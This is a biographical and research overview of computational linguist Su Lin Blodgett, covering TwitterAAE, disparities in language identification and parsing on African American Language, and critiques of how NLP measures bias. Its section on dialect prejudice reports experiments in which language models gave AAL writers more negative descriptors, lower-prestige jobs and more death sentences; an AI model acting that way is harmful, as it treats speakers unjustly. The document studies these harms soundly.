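# Su Lin Blodgett: Career and Research, from UMass Amherst to Microsoft Research Montréal

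## Education, posts and main collaborators

Su Lin Blodgett is a computer scientist who studies how language software can harm people and social groups. Blodgett earned a doctorate at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, joined Microsoft Research's Montréal laboratory in 2020, and moved in 2026 to Mila, an artificial intelligence institute in the same city.

Blodgett's work is probably best known for TwitterAAE, a dataset of tweets for studying how software handles African American Language, and a survey of 146 papers on "bias" in language software. Blodgett released the dataset with two colleagues in 2016 and published the survey with three Microsoft researchers in 2020. The survey criticised many of the papers for leaving it unclear who is harmed and how. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, a paper on automated content moderation, still cited the survey for this criticism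 in October 2026.

Blodgett works in natural language processing (NLP), the development of software that analyses or produces human language, such as translation programs, search engines, filters for abusive posts and chatbots. Developers built most of this software on Mainstream U.S. English (MUSE), the socially favoured variety of American English that schools teach and newspapers print. African American Language (AAL) refers to the language varieties used by and among African Americans.

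AAL is as rule-governed as MUSE, and some of its rules draw distinctions that MUSE has no single word for. For example, "She BIN married", with BIN stressed, means that she married long ago and is still married. Someone who knows only MUSE may hear "she has been married" and think the marriage is over. Blodgett's early papers use the term African-American English (AAE), hence the name TwitterAAE.

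Blodgett interned with the FATE group at Microsoft Research in New York and then joined the one in Montréal. FATE stands for Fairness, Accountability, Transparency and Ethics, and is Microsoft Research's name for its groups that study the social effects of computing.

### From mathematics to NLP

Blodgett graduated in mathematics from Wellesley College in 2015 and began graduate work in computer science at UMass Amherst the same year. According to Blodgett's personal website, this work took place in the Statistical Social Language Analysis Lab under the supervision of Brendan O'Connor, who works on NLP and its uses in social science. Blodgett received a master's degree in 2018. A National Science Foundation graduate fellowship funded part of the graduate work.

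In the acknowledgments of the dissertation *Sociolinguistically Driven Approaches for Just Natural Language Processing*, Blodgett (2021) credits O'Connor with the introduction to both NLP and computational sociolinguistics, which uses computers to study how language varies between groups and places. Blodgett feels lucky "to have stumbled into his lab". The two wrote together on AAL throughout the doctorate, and O'Connor chaired the dissertation committee.

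The linguist Lisa Green, a specialist in the grammar of AAL, was also involved from the start. She was the second author, between Blodgett and O'Connor, of Blodgett's first full conference paper, which introduced TwitterAAE in 2016. Her expertise mattered because a statistical model can pick out tweets whose words are associated with certain neighbourhoods, but judging whether the model has found AAL requires knowledge of AAL grammar. Blodgett took the example sentences for the grammatical features examined in her dissertation from Green's 2002 book. Green also sat on the dissertation committee.

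By the autumn of 2018, Blodgett had co-designed and was co-teaching a first-year seminar at UMass on ethical issues around AI and big data.

The larger change came in the summer of 2019, when Blodgett interned at Microsoft Research New York City. Blodgett lists three people from that summer: Solon Barocas, who works on the ethics of machine learning; Hal Daumé III, who works on NLP; and Hanna Wallach, who works on machine learning and its intersection with the social sciences. By the end of the year, the four had presented a critique titled "Debunking Debiasing" at two academic meetings. The same four wrote the 2020 survey.

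The partnership continued for years after the internship. Wallach joined the dissertation committee, whose fourth member was the NLP researcher Mohit Iyyer. In the acknowledgments, Blodgett thanks all three New York mentors and says they "continue to be" mentors and collaborators. The order of the chapters suggests how the internship changed Blodgett's research. The early chapters are about collecting AAL and testing software on it. From the fifth chapter on, the subject is bias in NLP more broadly and whether researchers measure it well, and these chapters include the work with Barocas, Daumé and Wallach. The internship brought in people who had thought hard about measurement, but it doesn't fully explain the change, since Blodgett and O'Connor had already taken a paper on racial disparity in NLP to a workshop on fairness in 2017.

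### Microsoft Research Montréal

Blodgett joined the Montréal FATE group as a postdoctoral researcher in 2020, before finishing the dissertation, and turned down a Computing Innovation Fellowship from the National Science Foundation that year. The dissertation's title page is dated February 2021, but the university's repository files it under April, so both months appear in citations. That spring, AIhub's *Radical AI podcast featuring Su Lin Blodgett* (2021) introduced Blodgett as a postdoctoral researcher who had completed a doctorate and would discuss what "bias" means and whether anyone can remove it entirely from AI systems.

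Two promotions followed. Blodgett announced the post of senior researcher in May 2022 and that of principal researcher in September 2025.

The Montréal group dates from around 2020 and was still young when Blodgett arrived. In an undated description, Microsoft Research calls it "a new team" that aims to understand the limits of computational systems and their effects on individuals and societies. According to the description, the team studies responsible natural language generation, meaning software that writes text, together with methods for discovering what might go wrong with it; toxic or addictive behaviour on online systems; and harm from information systems that serve several parties at once. Members use quantitative and qualitative methods and work closely with the teams behind products such as Bing, Office and Xbox.

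That closeness to products set the job apart from a university post, and it is relevant to reading the later papers. A researcher in such a group can ask the engineers who have to test a system before its release which published tests they use, but is also paid by a company that sells the systems. In a profile for Microsoft, Blodgett described the task as "anticipating, measuring, and mitigating harms arising from language technologies", along with supporting NLP practitioners in their ethical work.

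Alexandra Olteanu was Blodgett's closest colleague in Montréal. Mila lists Olteanu as a principal researcher at Microsoft and a founding member of the FATE Montréal team. Their first joint paper, whose co-authors included Wallach, came out in 2021 and examined datasets intended to measure stereotyping. Olteanu also co-wrote a large share of Blodgett's later publications. Q. Vera Liao, who studies how people interact with AI systems, was another colleague at the Montréal laboratory and has since moved to the University of Michigan.

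The Montréal FATE group was small. A version of its members' page at Microsoft Research that already gives Blodgett's last title there lists two people, Blodgett and Olteanu. They had help with their many papers, some of it from New York. The team belonged to a wider FATE effort across Microsoft Research, and Wallach, Barocas and Daumé were frequent co-authors.

Much of the rest came from doctoral students who interned at Microsoft. Kaitlyn Zhou of Stanford and Lucy Li of Berkeley were interns in 2021. Myra Cheng, also of Stanford, and Alicia DeVrio and Lisa Egede, both of Carnegie Mellon, followed in 2024. In news items on the personal website, Blodgett regularly says who led a paper, and it is often an intern. So "Blodgett's work" on text generation or human-like chatbots is likely to have a different first author, with Blodgett as one of the senior researchers.

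### The move to Mila

By April 2026, Blodgett was no longer at Microsoft. Blodgett wrote on a personal website of having "previously" been a principal researcher there, roughly half a year after announcing the promotion to that role. The organisers' list for the 2026 FAccT, a yearly conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, gave Blodgett's affiliation as Mila. The website gives no reason for the change.

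Mila's directory entry, *Portrait of Su Lin Blodgett*, lists Blodgett as an "Independent visiting researcher" and a supervisor. The French version, *Portrait de Su Lin Blodgett*, gave the same title in late November 2026 and listed no newer post. Mila describes itself as a community of more than 1,000 machine learning researchers, with AI ethics among its main areas.

A Mila affiliation alone would prove little, because some of the institute's members, including Olteanu, work in industry. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (Liu, Goel and colleagues, June 2026) lists both Blodgett and Olteanu under Mila, while the FAccT list from the same year has Olteanu at Microsoft Research Montréal. For Blodgett, the evidence also includes the past tense on the website and a footnote in *Learning by Chatting?* (Mittal, Blodgett and Liao, 2026), a study of how people learn with ChatGPT and with Google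 Search. According to the footnote, all three did the work while at Microsoft Research Montréal, but the paper lists their affiliations as Georgia Tech, Mila and Michigan.

Blodgett had already worked with Mila, co-supervising students on its joint projects with Microsoft since 2021 and lecturing at its summer school on responsible AI and human rights in 2024 and 2025. One of those students was Yu Lu Liu, then at McGill University in Montréal. Liu led papers with Blodgett in 2023 and 2024, on text summarisation and on the design of benchmarks, and is the first author of the erasure paper. Jackie Chi Kit Cheung, who teaches at McGill and holds a research chair at Mila, is an author of all three. Liu and colleagues note that the erasure project began under a collaboration and grant between Microsoft Research and Mila. At least some of the joint work continued after Blodgett changed employer.

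### Conference service

Blodgett was also ethics co-chair in 2022 for the main yearly NLP conference, run by the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). Ethics chairs deal with submissions that reviewers have flagged for possible harm, such as a dataset that exposes the people in it. Blodgett took on a similar role in 2025 for COLING, another large computational linguistics conference.

Blodgett has had a longer commitment to a series of workshops that bring together NLP and human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers and how to design for them. NLP researchers tend to score a system against a fixed dataset, while HCI researchers are more likely to watch or interview the people who use it. Blodgett organised the first workshop in 2021 with O'Connor (the Amherst supervisor), Wallach (one of the New York mentors), Michael Madaio and Qian Yang. Further editions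 followed in 2022, 2024 and 2025, each at a major NLP conference. Blodgett, Liao and Olteanu also took the subject to CHI, the leading HCI conference, with a 2022 panel on foreseeing harms from language technologies.

The biggest of these jobs was at FAccT, where Blodgett was one of three general chairs for 2026, with Robert Soden of the University of Toronto and Zee Talat of the University of Edinburgh, a co-author of Blodgett's since 2021. UT Austin School of Information's *iSchool Researchers Bring Open Source AI Fairness and Accountability ACM FAccT 2026* (2026) calls the meeting "the leading interdisciplinary venue for research on the social impacts of algorithmic systems". Blodgett had helped to teach a tutorial there in 2020 on the meaning and measurement of bias, with Barocas, Daumé, Wallach and Abigail Jacobs.

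General chairs are responsible for the whole event, including its dates. In a note on the FAccT website, the three chairs explained that they had chosen June 27 to 30 after consulting organisers and contacts in Québec and the rest of Canada. They said the dates avoided two holidays and other large conferences but ran into a weekend. The plan later changed, and the conference met from June 25 to 28 at a different Montréal hotel.

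Separate program chairs, including Madaio, ran the selection of papers. They received a record 985 submissions, about a fifth more than the year before, and accepted 325, according to FAccT (2026). The largest group of accepted papers, 115, listed evaluation and evaluation practices as their main subject. Blodgett's research had centred on this subject for several years by then.

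## Doctoral research on African American Language

Language software came to be based on MUSE largely because it learns from written examples. People spoke AAL far more than they wrote it, and formal institutions treated it as illegitimate, so little of it appeared in the published writing that developers used. Then social media led millions of people to write much as they talk, and companies and researchers began to run their existing tools on the posts, for instance to measure opinion.

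Blodgett and O'Connor (2017), in *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing*, quote the tweet "Bored af den my phone finna die!!!", in which "den" means "then" and "finna" marks something that is about to happen. The popular language identification program langid.py classified the tweet as Danish with more than 99.9% confidence.

To find out how common such errors were, Blodgett first needed a large amount of written AAL. Earlier researchers had searched Twitter for known AAL words or collected hip-hop lyrics and subtitles from *The Wire*. Keyword searches mainly find usages that researchers already know. In *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016) instead started with the locations people tweeted from.

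### Building TwitterAAE

The three had an archive of 16 billion tweets from 2013. About 90 million carried coordinates inside a U.S. census block group, an area that typically has 600 to 3,000 residents. To focus on casual conversation, they dropped retweets, posts with links or several hashtags, and everything by users with 1,000 or more followers. That left 59.2 million tweets from 2.8 million users. For each user, they averaged the shares of white, Black, Hispanic and Asian residents in the block groups the tweets came from.

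Blodgett and her coauthors first tried listing the words tweeted from areas with the highest average Black population and collecting the users who wrote those words often. The cut-offs were arbitrary, and the method missed people who use AAL only some of the time. So they built a mixed-membership model, in which one person's tweets, and even the words within one tweet, can belong to different groups.

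The model has four "topics", one for each census category. A topic is just a list of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary. The mix of topics in a tweet tends to follow the author's census figures but can depart from them. Nobody knows beforehand which topic a given word belongs to, so the fitting procedure, called Gibbs sampling, starts with provisional assignments and revisits every word in the collection 300 times. At each visit it draws a new topic for the word, with these probabilities:

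$$P(k) \propto \frac{\beta/V + N_{wk}}{\beta + N_k} \times \frac{\alpha\pi_{uk} + N_{mk}}{\alpha + N_m}$$

The symbols mean the following:

- $P(k)$ is the probability that the word under revision gets topic $k$, given the current topics of all the other words.
- $N_{wk}$ is how often the word $w$ has topic $k$ anywhere in the collection, and $N_k$ is how many words of any kind have that topic.
- $N_{mk}$ is how many words in the same message $m$ have topic $k$, and $N_m$ is how many words the message has. All four counts leave out the word under revision.
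- $\pi_{uk}$ is the share of group $k$ in the census average of user $u$, and $\alpha$ sets how heavily that share counts.
- $V$ is the size of the vocabulary, 191,873 words, and $\beta$ is a smoothing constant that keeps the probability of a rare word above zero.

The first fraction measures how typical the word is of the topic. The second, the message factor, measures how well the topic fits the rest of the tweet and its author. The sign $\propto$ means "proportional to", so the procedure computes the product for all four topics and scales the results to add up to 1.

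Suppose a user has a census average of 0.3 AA (African American) and 0.6 white, and $\alpha$ is 10, the value the researchers chose. The user writes a nine-word tweet, and the model is revising the topic of the ninth word. Of the other eight words, five currently have the AA topic, two have the white topic and one has a different topic. The message factor for AA is (5 + 10 × 0.3) / (8 + 10), or 8/18. For white it is (2 + 10 × 0.6) / (8 + 10), also 8/18. The other words in the tweet offset the neighbourhood's two-to-one ratio of white to AA, so the ninth word's topic depends on the word itself. If it is "iont" ("I don't"), which the fitted model makes about 930 times as probable under the AA topic as outside it, it will almost certainly be assigned to AA.

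With $\alpha$ set to 10, the census figures count for as much as ten words, slightly more than an average tweet contains. The researchers called choosing this value "an inherently difficult problem", since race and the use of AAL match only roughly. They also had to experiment with the number of topics. When they used only two, AA and everything else, Spanish words ended up in the AA topic. Using four moved the Spanish words out of the AA topic and into the "Asian" topic, which partly served to collect foreign languages.

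They therefore used only the AA and white topics for comparisons. They kept users with at least 80% of their words in one of these topics and less than 5% in the Hispanic and Asian topics combined. This produced an AA-aligned corpus of 830,000 tweets and a white-aligned corpus of 7.3 million. The whole collection is called TwitterAAE.

The model was built without any knowledge of AAL grammar or pronunciation, so the researchers could check it against known features of AAL. They took 31 spellings that earlier studies had linked to AAL pronunciation, such as "dey" for "they". Thirty were more strongly associated with the AA topic, 13 of them by a factor of 100 or more. The exception was "brotha", which seems to have passed into general use. Three grammatical features of AAL were also more common in the AA-aligned corpus than in the white-aligned one. Habitual "be", which describes something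 that happens repeatedly, as in "I be tripping", was about 12 times as frequent. "Gone" or "gon" as a future marker was about 14 times as frequent, and "done" as a marker of completed action about 9 times.

These AAL grammatical constructions became more common as a tweet's AA score rose to 70 to 80%, but less common above that, possibly because the highest-scoring tweets were shorter.

### The limits of a neighbourhood proxy

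A neighbourhood is a weak guide to how any one resident talks. Many African Americans do not speak AAL, some AAL speakers are not African American, and people tweet from places where they do not live. Blodgett and colleagues accepted this from the start, writing that the census average could be read as the probability of a user's race only "under strong assumptions". They preferred to treat it as a rough proxy for the likely demographics of the author and the neighbourhood. A year later, Blodgett and O'Connor explained that they hesitated to call the two corpora "AAE" and standard English because, technically, the model had only found language that correlates with demographics. They therefore used the term "AA-aligned".

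Even with a better proxy, AAL would have no sharp boundary. In the dissertation, Blodgett considers two alternatives. Researchers could collect text from people who identify themselves as African American, but NLP datasets rarely record this, and asking for it adds to the surveillance that minority communities already face. Or they could look for the grammatical features that linguists associate with AAL, but it is unclear how many features make a sentence AAL, or whether a single spelling is enough. The lists of features also come largely from early studies of young, urban, working-class men. Blodgett concludes that no reliable or straightforward criteria exist. Some linguists have stopped treating languages as bounded objects and speak of resources that people draw on, but Blodgett sees no way to use that view to measure how well software works for different groups.

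Blodgett also raises the objection that some African Americans may find the label itself racist because it marks their communities' speech as something other than English, especially since nobody speaks of "white American language".

The proxy is more defensible for comparing software than for classifying people. Ordinary MUSE tweets in the AA-aligned corpus would tend to shrink the measured gap. But the 80% threshold selects the users with the most distinctive wording, so the gap for a typical AAL speaker could be smaller than the one in the corpus. The figures that follow are better as evidence that a disparity exists than as estimates of its size for all speakers.

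The dissertation also includes a second set of tweets, which Blodgett selected by grammar. It covers nine grammatical features and includes locations, so that linguists can study how AAL varies between regions. One feature, stressed BIN, is hard to find in writing because the stress carries the meaning, but the researchers could find it where writers had put the word in capitals.

### Language identification

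Software that processes posts often identifies their language first. An analyst of American opinion may then discard every post not labelled English, without noticing any that were mislabelled. Blodgett and colleagues found that langid.py labelled 13.2% of AA-aligned tweets as non-English, against 7.6% of white-aligned ones. With Twitter's own labels, the figures were 8.4% and 5.9%, or 24.4% and 17.6% if a missing label counted as non-English. Nearly all of these labels were wrong; the researchers read 300 of the tweets labelled non-English and found only three that were clearly in another language.

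The researchers addressed this by combining langid.py with their demographic model. When langid.py labelled a tweet as non-English, the demographic model scored it, and the combined system changed the label to English if the AA, white and Hispanic topics together accounted for at least 90%. On 2.2 million new tweets from 2014, this raised the share labelled English from 80.1% to 99.5% for strongly AA-aligned tweets and from 96.8% to 99.9% for strongly white-aligned tweets. The gap fell from 16.7 percentage points to 0.4. Part of this improvement was guaranteed because the same model selected the test tweets and corrected their labels. A manual check provides more convincing evidence. The researchers read about 600 tweets that the combined system had labelled English, and all those they could judge were English.

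The AA-aligned tweets were often shorter than the others, and the language of short texts is harder to identify, so Blodgett and O'Connor tested whether length explained the gap. They used 20,000 tweets in four length bands, with 2,500 tweets per group in each band. They also added commercial services from IBM and Microsoft, which they queried in May 2017. Google's service returned an error for every tweet. The table shows the share of tweets labelled English in the shortest band, and the gap in percentage points for the shortest and longest bands.

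| System | AA-aligned, up to 5 words | White-aligned, up to 5 words | Gap, up to 5 words | Gap, over 15 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| langid.py | 68.0% | 70.8% | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| IBM Watson | 62.8% | 77.9% | 15.1 | 1.6 |
| Microsoft Azure | 87.6% | 94.2% | 6.6 | 0.4 |
| Twitter | 54.0% | 73.7% | 19.7 | −3.0 |

White-aligned tweets did better in 15 of the 16 comparisons, so length did not fully explain the gap. Length still mattered a great deal, and for the longest tweets Twitter's labels favoured the AA-aligned group. Blodgett and O'Connor noted that the differences were often only a few points. But 41.7% of AA-aligned messages had five words or fewer, the band with the largest gaps for three of the four systems. An analyst who relied on Twitter's labels for these short messages would undercount African American opinions by 27% relative to white opinions (1 − 54.0/73.7).

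### Dependency parsing

A dependency parser may still make errors on tweets that pass the language filter. It works out the grammar of a sentence by linking each word to the word it depends on, such as a subject to its verb. Other programs use these links to extract who did what. In a first test on 100 tweets per group, Blodgett and colleagues checked only the links around the main word of each tweet. The parser SyntaxNet found 80.4% of these links in white-aligned tweets and 64.0% in AA-aligned ones. Stanford's CoreNLP found 71.0% and 50.0%, respectively.

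In *Twitter Universal Dependency Parsing for African-American and Mainstream American English*, Blodgett, Wei and O'Connor (2018) followed this up by annotating the full grammatical structure of 250 tweets per group. They had to decide how to represent structures that the existing annotation scheme did not cover. In "MY bestfrienddd mad at me tho", for example, mainstream American English would have "is" before "mad". They linked "bestfrienddd" directly to "mad" without adding a verb, so that the analysis did not treat the sentence as a mistake.

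They then tried three ways to improve two parsers, UDPipe and Deep Biaffine, without training them on the new tweets. The first replaced the standard tagger, which labels words as nouns, verbs and so on, with one made for Twitter. The second added word embeddings (numerical representations of words) learned from TwitterAAE. The third automatically rewrote ordinary training sentences, for example by deleting an "is" or inserting hashtags. The scores below are the percentage of words with both the right link and the right grammatical label.

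| Parser and setting | AA-aligned | White-aligned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| UDPipe, standard tagger | 43.0 | 57.0 | 14.0 |
| UDPipe, Twitter tagger | 50.2 | 56.1 | 5.9 |
| UDPipe, Twitter tagger, TwitterAAE embeddings, rewritten sentences | 59.9 | 68.1 | 8.2 |
| Deep Biaffine, Twitter tagger, standard embeddings | 56.1 | 67.7 | 11.6 |
| Deep Biaffine, Twitter tagger, TwitterAAE embeddings, rewritten sentences | 59.9 | 70.8 | 10.9 |

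The Twitter tagger narrowed the gap the most. It raised UDPipe's score on AA-aligned tweets by 7.2 points and slightly lowered its score on white-aligned ones. It helped especially with AAL spellings, where the number of correct links rose from 13 to 49 out of 80, compared with a rise from 24 to 31 out of 44 for sentences with a dropped "is" or "are".

The embeddings and rewritten sentences raised UDPipe's accuracy for both groups, but more for the white-aligned tweets, so the gap widened again. This surprised the researchers, since some of the rewritten sentences imitated AAL. They suspected that UDPipe could use the new vocabulary within MUSE-like sentences but still parsed AAL sentence structure poorly.

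Blodgett and colleagues left open whether a smaller gap is better than higher accuracy, saying that it depends on the use. For counting opinions, equal accuracy may matter more, because unequal errors distort the comparison between groups. For someone who only wants software to understand AAL, the setting with the smallest gap would be a poor choice, because its score on AA-aligned tweets was almost ten points below the best one. *TweetIE WNUT2022* (2022) reports that a later parser scored 4.0 points above the previous best result for social media English, with less disparity between the two varieties.

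### What the errors mean for speakers

In 2019, teams led by Thomas Davidson and Maarten Sap drew on TwitterAAE in studies of hate-speech detection. *Language (Technology) is Power* (2020), Blodgett's survey of "bias" research, cites both studies for the finding that toxicity detectors score tweets with AAL features as more offensive than tweets without them. A platform that relies on such a detector could remove harmless posts because they contain AAL features.

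Between July and September 2021, Jay Cunningham, an intern with Microsoft's FATE group, interviewed 19 African American speakers of AAL about their experience, which none of these experiments involved. In *Understanding the Impacts of Language Technologies' Performance Disparities* (2024), Cunningham, Blodgett and colleagues describe the "invisible labor" these speakers put into making software work. Most talked about voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa. Some repeated or corrected what they had said, some gave up and typed, and one left the Google Home to a daughter or someone else because it "never understands". Others switched to MUSE from the start, and one participant said, "You have to alter your voice to make it more white sounding".

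Error rates can miss the effort speakers make to be understood. If a speaker switches to Mainstream U.S. English and the assistant then obeys, the exchange looks like a success. Cunningham and colleagues suggest counting how often users correct a system or change the way they speak.

The participants wanted different things. One objected that the writing tool Grammarly treats AAL as a typo: "I meant what I said." Another turned autocorrect off for text messages but loved it for professional email. Several blamed the failures on a lack of Black developers or of AAL in the training data. A story quoted in the 2020 survey suggests a commercial reason as well. An employee working on Australian, Singaporean and Indian English asked about African American English, and the boss replied that "Apple products are for the premium market."

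Cunningham recruited participants partly through message boards at a large technology company, and the interview questions were directly about negative experiences. The interviews therefore show what kinds of extra work people do, but not how common it is.

### Dialect prejudice in language models

A chatbot may process AAL accurately and still produce less favorable judgments of the person who wrote it. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues tested for this in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), using more than 2,000 tweets in AAL and versions of the same tweets in standard English. Pairing the tweets avoids a weakness of the TwitterAAE comparisons, in which the two sets of tweets come from different people and may differ in subject as well as language.

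The models had to choose words to describe each writer. Gupta reports in *ChatGPT and other AI tools are full of hidden racial biases* that ChatGPT's words for the AAL writers averaged −1.2 on a scale from −2 to +2. When the prompt mentioned Black people openly, its words averaged 1.3. In a made-up murder case, three models chose the death penalty for about 28% of defendants who wrote in AAL and 23% of those who wrote in standard English. Models also tended to match AAL writers with less prestigious jobs.

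*Nature* published the study with a commentary by Blodgett and Zeerak Talat, who judged the hidden prejudice more severe than any previously recorded in experiments. Psychologists had collected comparable word ratings from people since 1933, when the words used to describe Black people averaged about −1. The comparison is loose because those people described a named group, while the models described the writers of tweets.

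In *AI responds with racism to African American English* (2024), Blodgett and Talat also consider the remedy that AI companies had relied on, which was to train models on people's ratings of their answers. This training had made the models' open statements about Black people more favourable but left their hidden prejudice almost unchanged. They accept that current versions of the method seem not to work against covert stereotypes, but suggest that other kinds of feedback, or other ways of involving people, might. They also stress that language software can be unjust in how it distributes resources and opportunities, as well as in how it portrays groups. The court and job tests point to the danger of unjust distribution, although they involved no real defendants or applicants.

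Researchers have since tested models on AAL in many more tasks. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) examines how well models reason about AAL and explain their answers. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026), which cites Blodgett and O'Connor's 2017 paper, looks at how models themselves use AAL. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) tests whether they can recognise its features and write the next turn of a conversation. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) raises a complaint similar to the one about Grammarly and tries to reduce the problem by adjusting a model's internal activity as it runs.

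The prejudice has persisted too. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports that the bias grows when a model compares the varieties directly. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026), which covers adjectives relevant to housing, reports that all ten models tested associated both AAL and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative words than standard English with the same meaning. The models also associated each variety with its own set of stereotypes. In some contexts, the pattern reversed for Standard Nigerian English, which is prestigious in Nigeria. Since its speakers share a nationality and race with speakers of Pidgin, the models seem to respond to a variety's prestige as well as its speakers' identity.

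## The critique of how NLP defines and measures bias

The tests on AAL showed that widely used language software makes more errors on tweets aligned with African American neighbourhoods, but they did not establish why those errors matter or to whom. An error in grammatical analysis may not harm the speaker at all, but a wrong toxicity score may get their post deleted. In the later chapters of the dissertation, Blodgett argues that researchers have to name the harm they are worried about before anyone can judge whether they have measured it.

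Some of this criticism applies to Blodgett's own work. The 2020 survey, *Language (Technology) is Power*, includes a case study of six papers on AAL, two of them by Blodgett. Four of the six, including both of Blodgett's, only compare how well software works on text with and without AAL features. In the other two, the toxicity studies, the Davidson and Sap teams also give reasons why the difference matters. They mention the removal of posts, and that unequal scores may spread a low opinion of AAL and push its speakers to change how they write. But Blodgett and three coauthors fault all six papers for ignoring research on racial hierarchies in the U.S. and on attitudes to AAL and its speakers.

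### The 2020 survey

The four authors gave a talk in 2019 whose title, "Debunking Debiasing", referred to the remedies for bias. In the survey, they asked what researchers meant by "bias". They searched the ACL Anthology, the main online archive of NLP papers, for work available before May 2020 that contained the words "bias" or "fairness". They kept papers about social bias in NLP systems and dropped those that used the words in a technical sense or used NLP to study prejudice in society. They then followed citations to and from these papers. Finally, they checked machine learning, HCI and web conferences and found nothing new. The survey covers only written text, and 54 of its 146 papers deal with word embeddings.

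The four read every paper and coded its motivation and technique separately. They adapted a distinction between allocational and representational harms from earlier work by Barocas, Kate Crawford and others. An allocational harm arises when a system distributes resources or opportunities, such as loans or jobs, unfairly between groups. A representational harm arises when a system depicts a group less favourably than others, demeans it or fails to recognise that it exists. For example, a search engine that returns demeaning results for a group does representational harm even if no one is denied a job as a result.

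The table shows how many papers fell into each category. A paper could count in more than one row.

| Category | Motivation | Technique |
|---|---|---|
| Allocational harms | 30 | 4 |
| Stereotyping | 50 | 58 |
| Other representational harms | 52 | 43 |
| Questionable correlations between a system's behaviour and language associated with a group | 47 | 42 |
| Vague or unstated | 23 | 0 |
| Surveys, frameworks and meta-analyses | 20 | 20 |

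The mismatch is clearest in the first row, where thirty papers gave unfair allocation as a reason for their work but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. A typical paper on word embeddings warned that sexist associations might end up in software that filters résumés, but it measured only the associations, not their effect on résumé filtering.

Another 23 papers gave only a vague motivation or none. About a third had no apparent ethical concern and often focused only on accuracy. Even papers with a clear motivation often did not explain who would be harmed and how. One warned that if a system discriminates, "the user experience will be adversely affected", without describing the users or the effect.

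Researchers also used the same term for very different things. "Racial bias" could mean that an embedding placed African American names near unpleasant words, that a program assigned different emotions to sentences with different names, or that a toxicity detector rated tweets with AAL features as more toxic. The first two concern how software treats words that refer to people, and the third concerns how it treats what people write.

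These counts depend on what the four authors judged to be vague, but they published lists of the papers in each category, so readers can check the coding. A few disputed cases would not close the gap between 30 and four.

The survey ends with three recommendations:

- Researchers should draw on work outside NLP about language and social hierarchies, and treat representational harms as serious in their own right, without needing a résumé filter to justify the concern.
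- They should state why a system's behaviour is harmful, in what ways and to whom, along with the values behind that judgement.
- They should study how affected communities actually experience the software, and question the power that technologists hold over them. This includes asking whether anyone should build a given system at all.

### A taxonomy of representational harms

In her dissertation, Blodgett carries out the first recommendation at length. She separates language about people, which names groups and passes on beliefs about them, from language by people, which leads others to judge the speaker. For example, listeners rate statements as less credible when they come from non-native speakers, and courts may misunderstand or disbelieve witnesses who speak AAL. Linguists call the beliefs behind such judgements language ideologies. No variety is inherently better than another, so a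 belief that one sounds uneducated is a belief about the people who speak it.

From this Blodgett derives six kinds of representational harm.

| Harm | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Alienation | A system disregards a social category that shapes people's lives | A generated account of an atrocity does not name the group that suffered it |
| Quality of service | A system works worse for some people, or on text about them | Automatic video captions contain more errors for women and for Scottish speakers |
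| Stereotyping | A system repeats fixed, overgeneralised beliefs about a group | A digital assistant with a female persona responds coyly to harassment |
| Denigration and stigmatization | A system insults a group or treats its language as inferior | A sample prompt for the language model GPT-3 equates "standard" English with grammatical English |
| Erasure | A group, language or viewpoint disappears from view | Hate-speech filters remove harmless posts that mention disability |
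| Public participation | People lose the ability to join public discussion | An error at Facebook briefly stopped people from posting in Jinghpaw, a minority language of Myanmar |

Some of these harms begin in the data, before anyone uses the software. A standard collection of grammatically annotated text had 1.78 times as many words of Norwegian as of Hindi, although Norwegian had about 4.3 million speakers and Hindi more than 322 million in India alone. Blodgett also sees erasure in labelling data by majority vote. If three of five annotators consider a phrase harmless, the dataset records it as harmless, even if the other two belong to the group the phrase targets.

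Because the categories overlap, the taxonomy is more useful for noticing harms than for counting them. For example, a toxicity detector that penalizes AAL gives AAL speakers worse service, stigmatizes their variety, makes it less visible and keeps them out of public discussion.

Blodgett leaves one common finding out of the taxonomy, the mere fact that a system's output changes when a sentence mentions a different group. Such a difference may be harmful, but researchers have to show how. Blodgett considers the objection that any difference is troubling because it reinforces the idea that the categories matter, and replies that forcing identical outputs can also do harm. Many slurs are aimed at particular groups, so a detector that must score a slur the same whoever it targets ignores what those groups experience.

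### Measurement modelling and the name-swap test

To judge existing bias scores, Blodgett uses measurement modelling from the quantitative social sciences, mainly in a version by Abigail Jacobs and Wallach. Measurement modelling deals with concepts that researchers cannot observe directly, such as socioeconomic status. The abstract concept is called the construct, and the concrete procedure that stands in for it, such as measuring income, is called the operationalization. An operationalization can misrepresent its construct, since a college student, for example, may have a low income and high status.

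Researchers can then test how well the measure matches the construct by asking whether it looks plausible, covers the whole construct, leaves out unrelated things, agrees with established measures and predicts what it should. They also ask what happens when people use it. The measure must also be reliable, meaning that repeated measurements give similar results.

Blodgett applies this to a well-known test of sentiment analysis, software that estimates the emotion in a text. Svetlana Kiritchenko and Saif Mohammad published the test in 2018. It works as follows:

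1. Write template sentences with a gap for a person, such as "___ feels angry" or "I saw ___ in the market".
2. Fill the gap with first names associated with African Americans, such as Latisha and Jamel, and then with names associated with European Americans, such as Ellen and Frank.
3. Have the system score every sentence for an emotion, for instance anger.
4. Average the scores for each set of names and subtract one average from the other.
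5. Call the system biased if the difference is statistically significant.

The two researchers ran the test on 219 systems. Many gave higher scores for anger, fear and sadness to sentences with African American names.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad say they are measuring racial bias, which they operationalize through the templates, the names and the difference between the average scores. This procedure captures any difference, in either direction. A system that gave higher joy scores to sentences with African American names would fail, as would one that gave them higher anger scores. The anger scores fit a familiar stereotype, but Kiritchenko and Mohammad did not design the test to detect stereotypes. A significant difference also does not show that anyone is worse off.

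Blodgett calls the analysis important but asks where companies use these systems and what they decide with the scores. If a firm sends the angriest complaints to a manager, the construct could be unequal treatment of customers, and a better test would compare which real complaints reach the manager. For a firm that only tracks the average mood of its reviews, the same difference in scores might matter much less.

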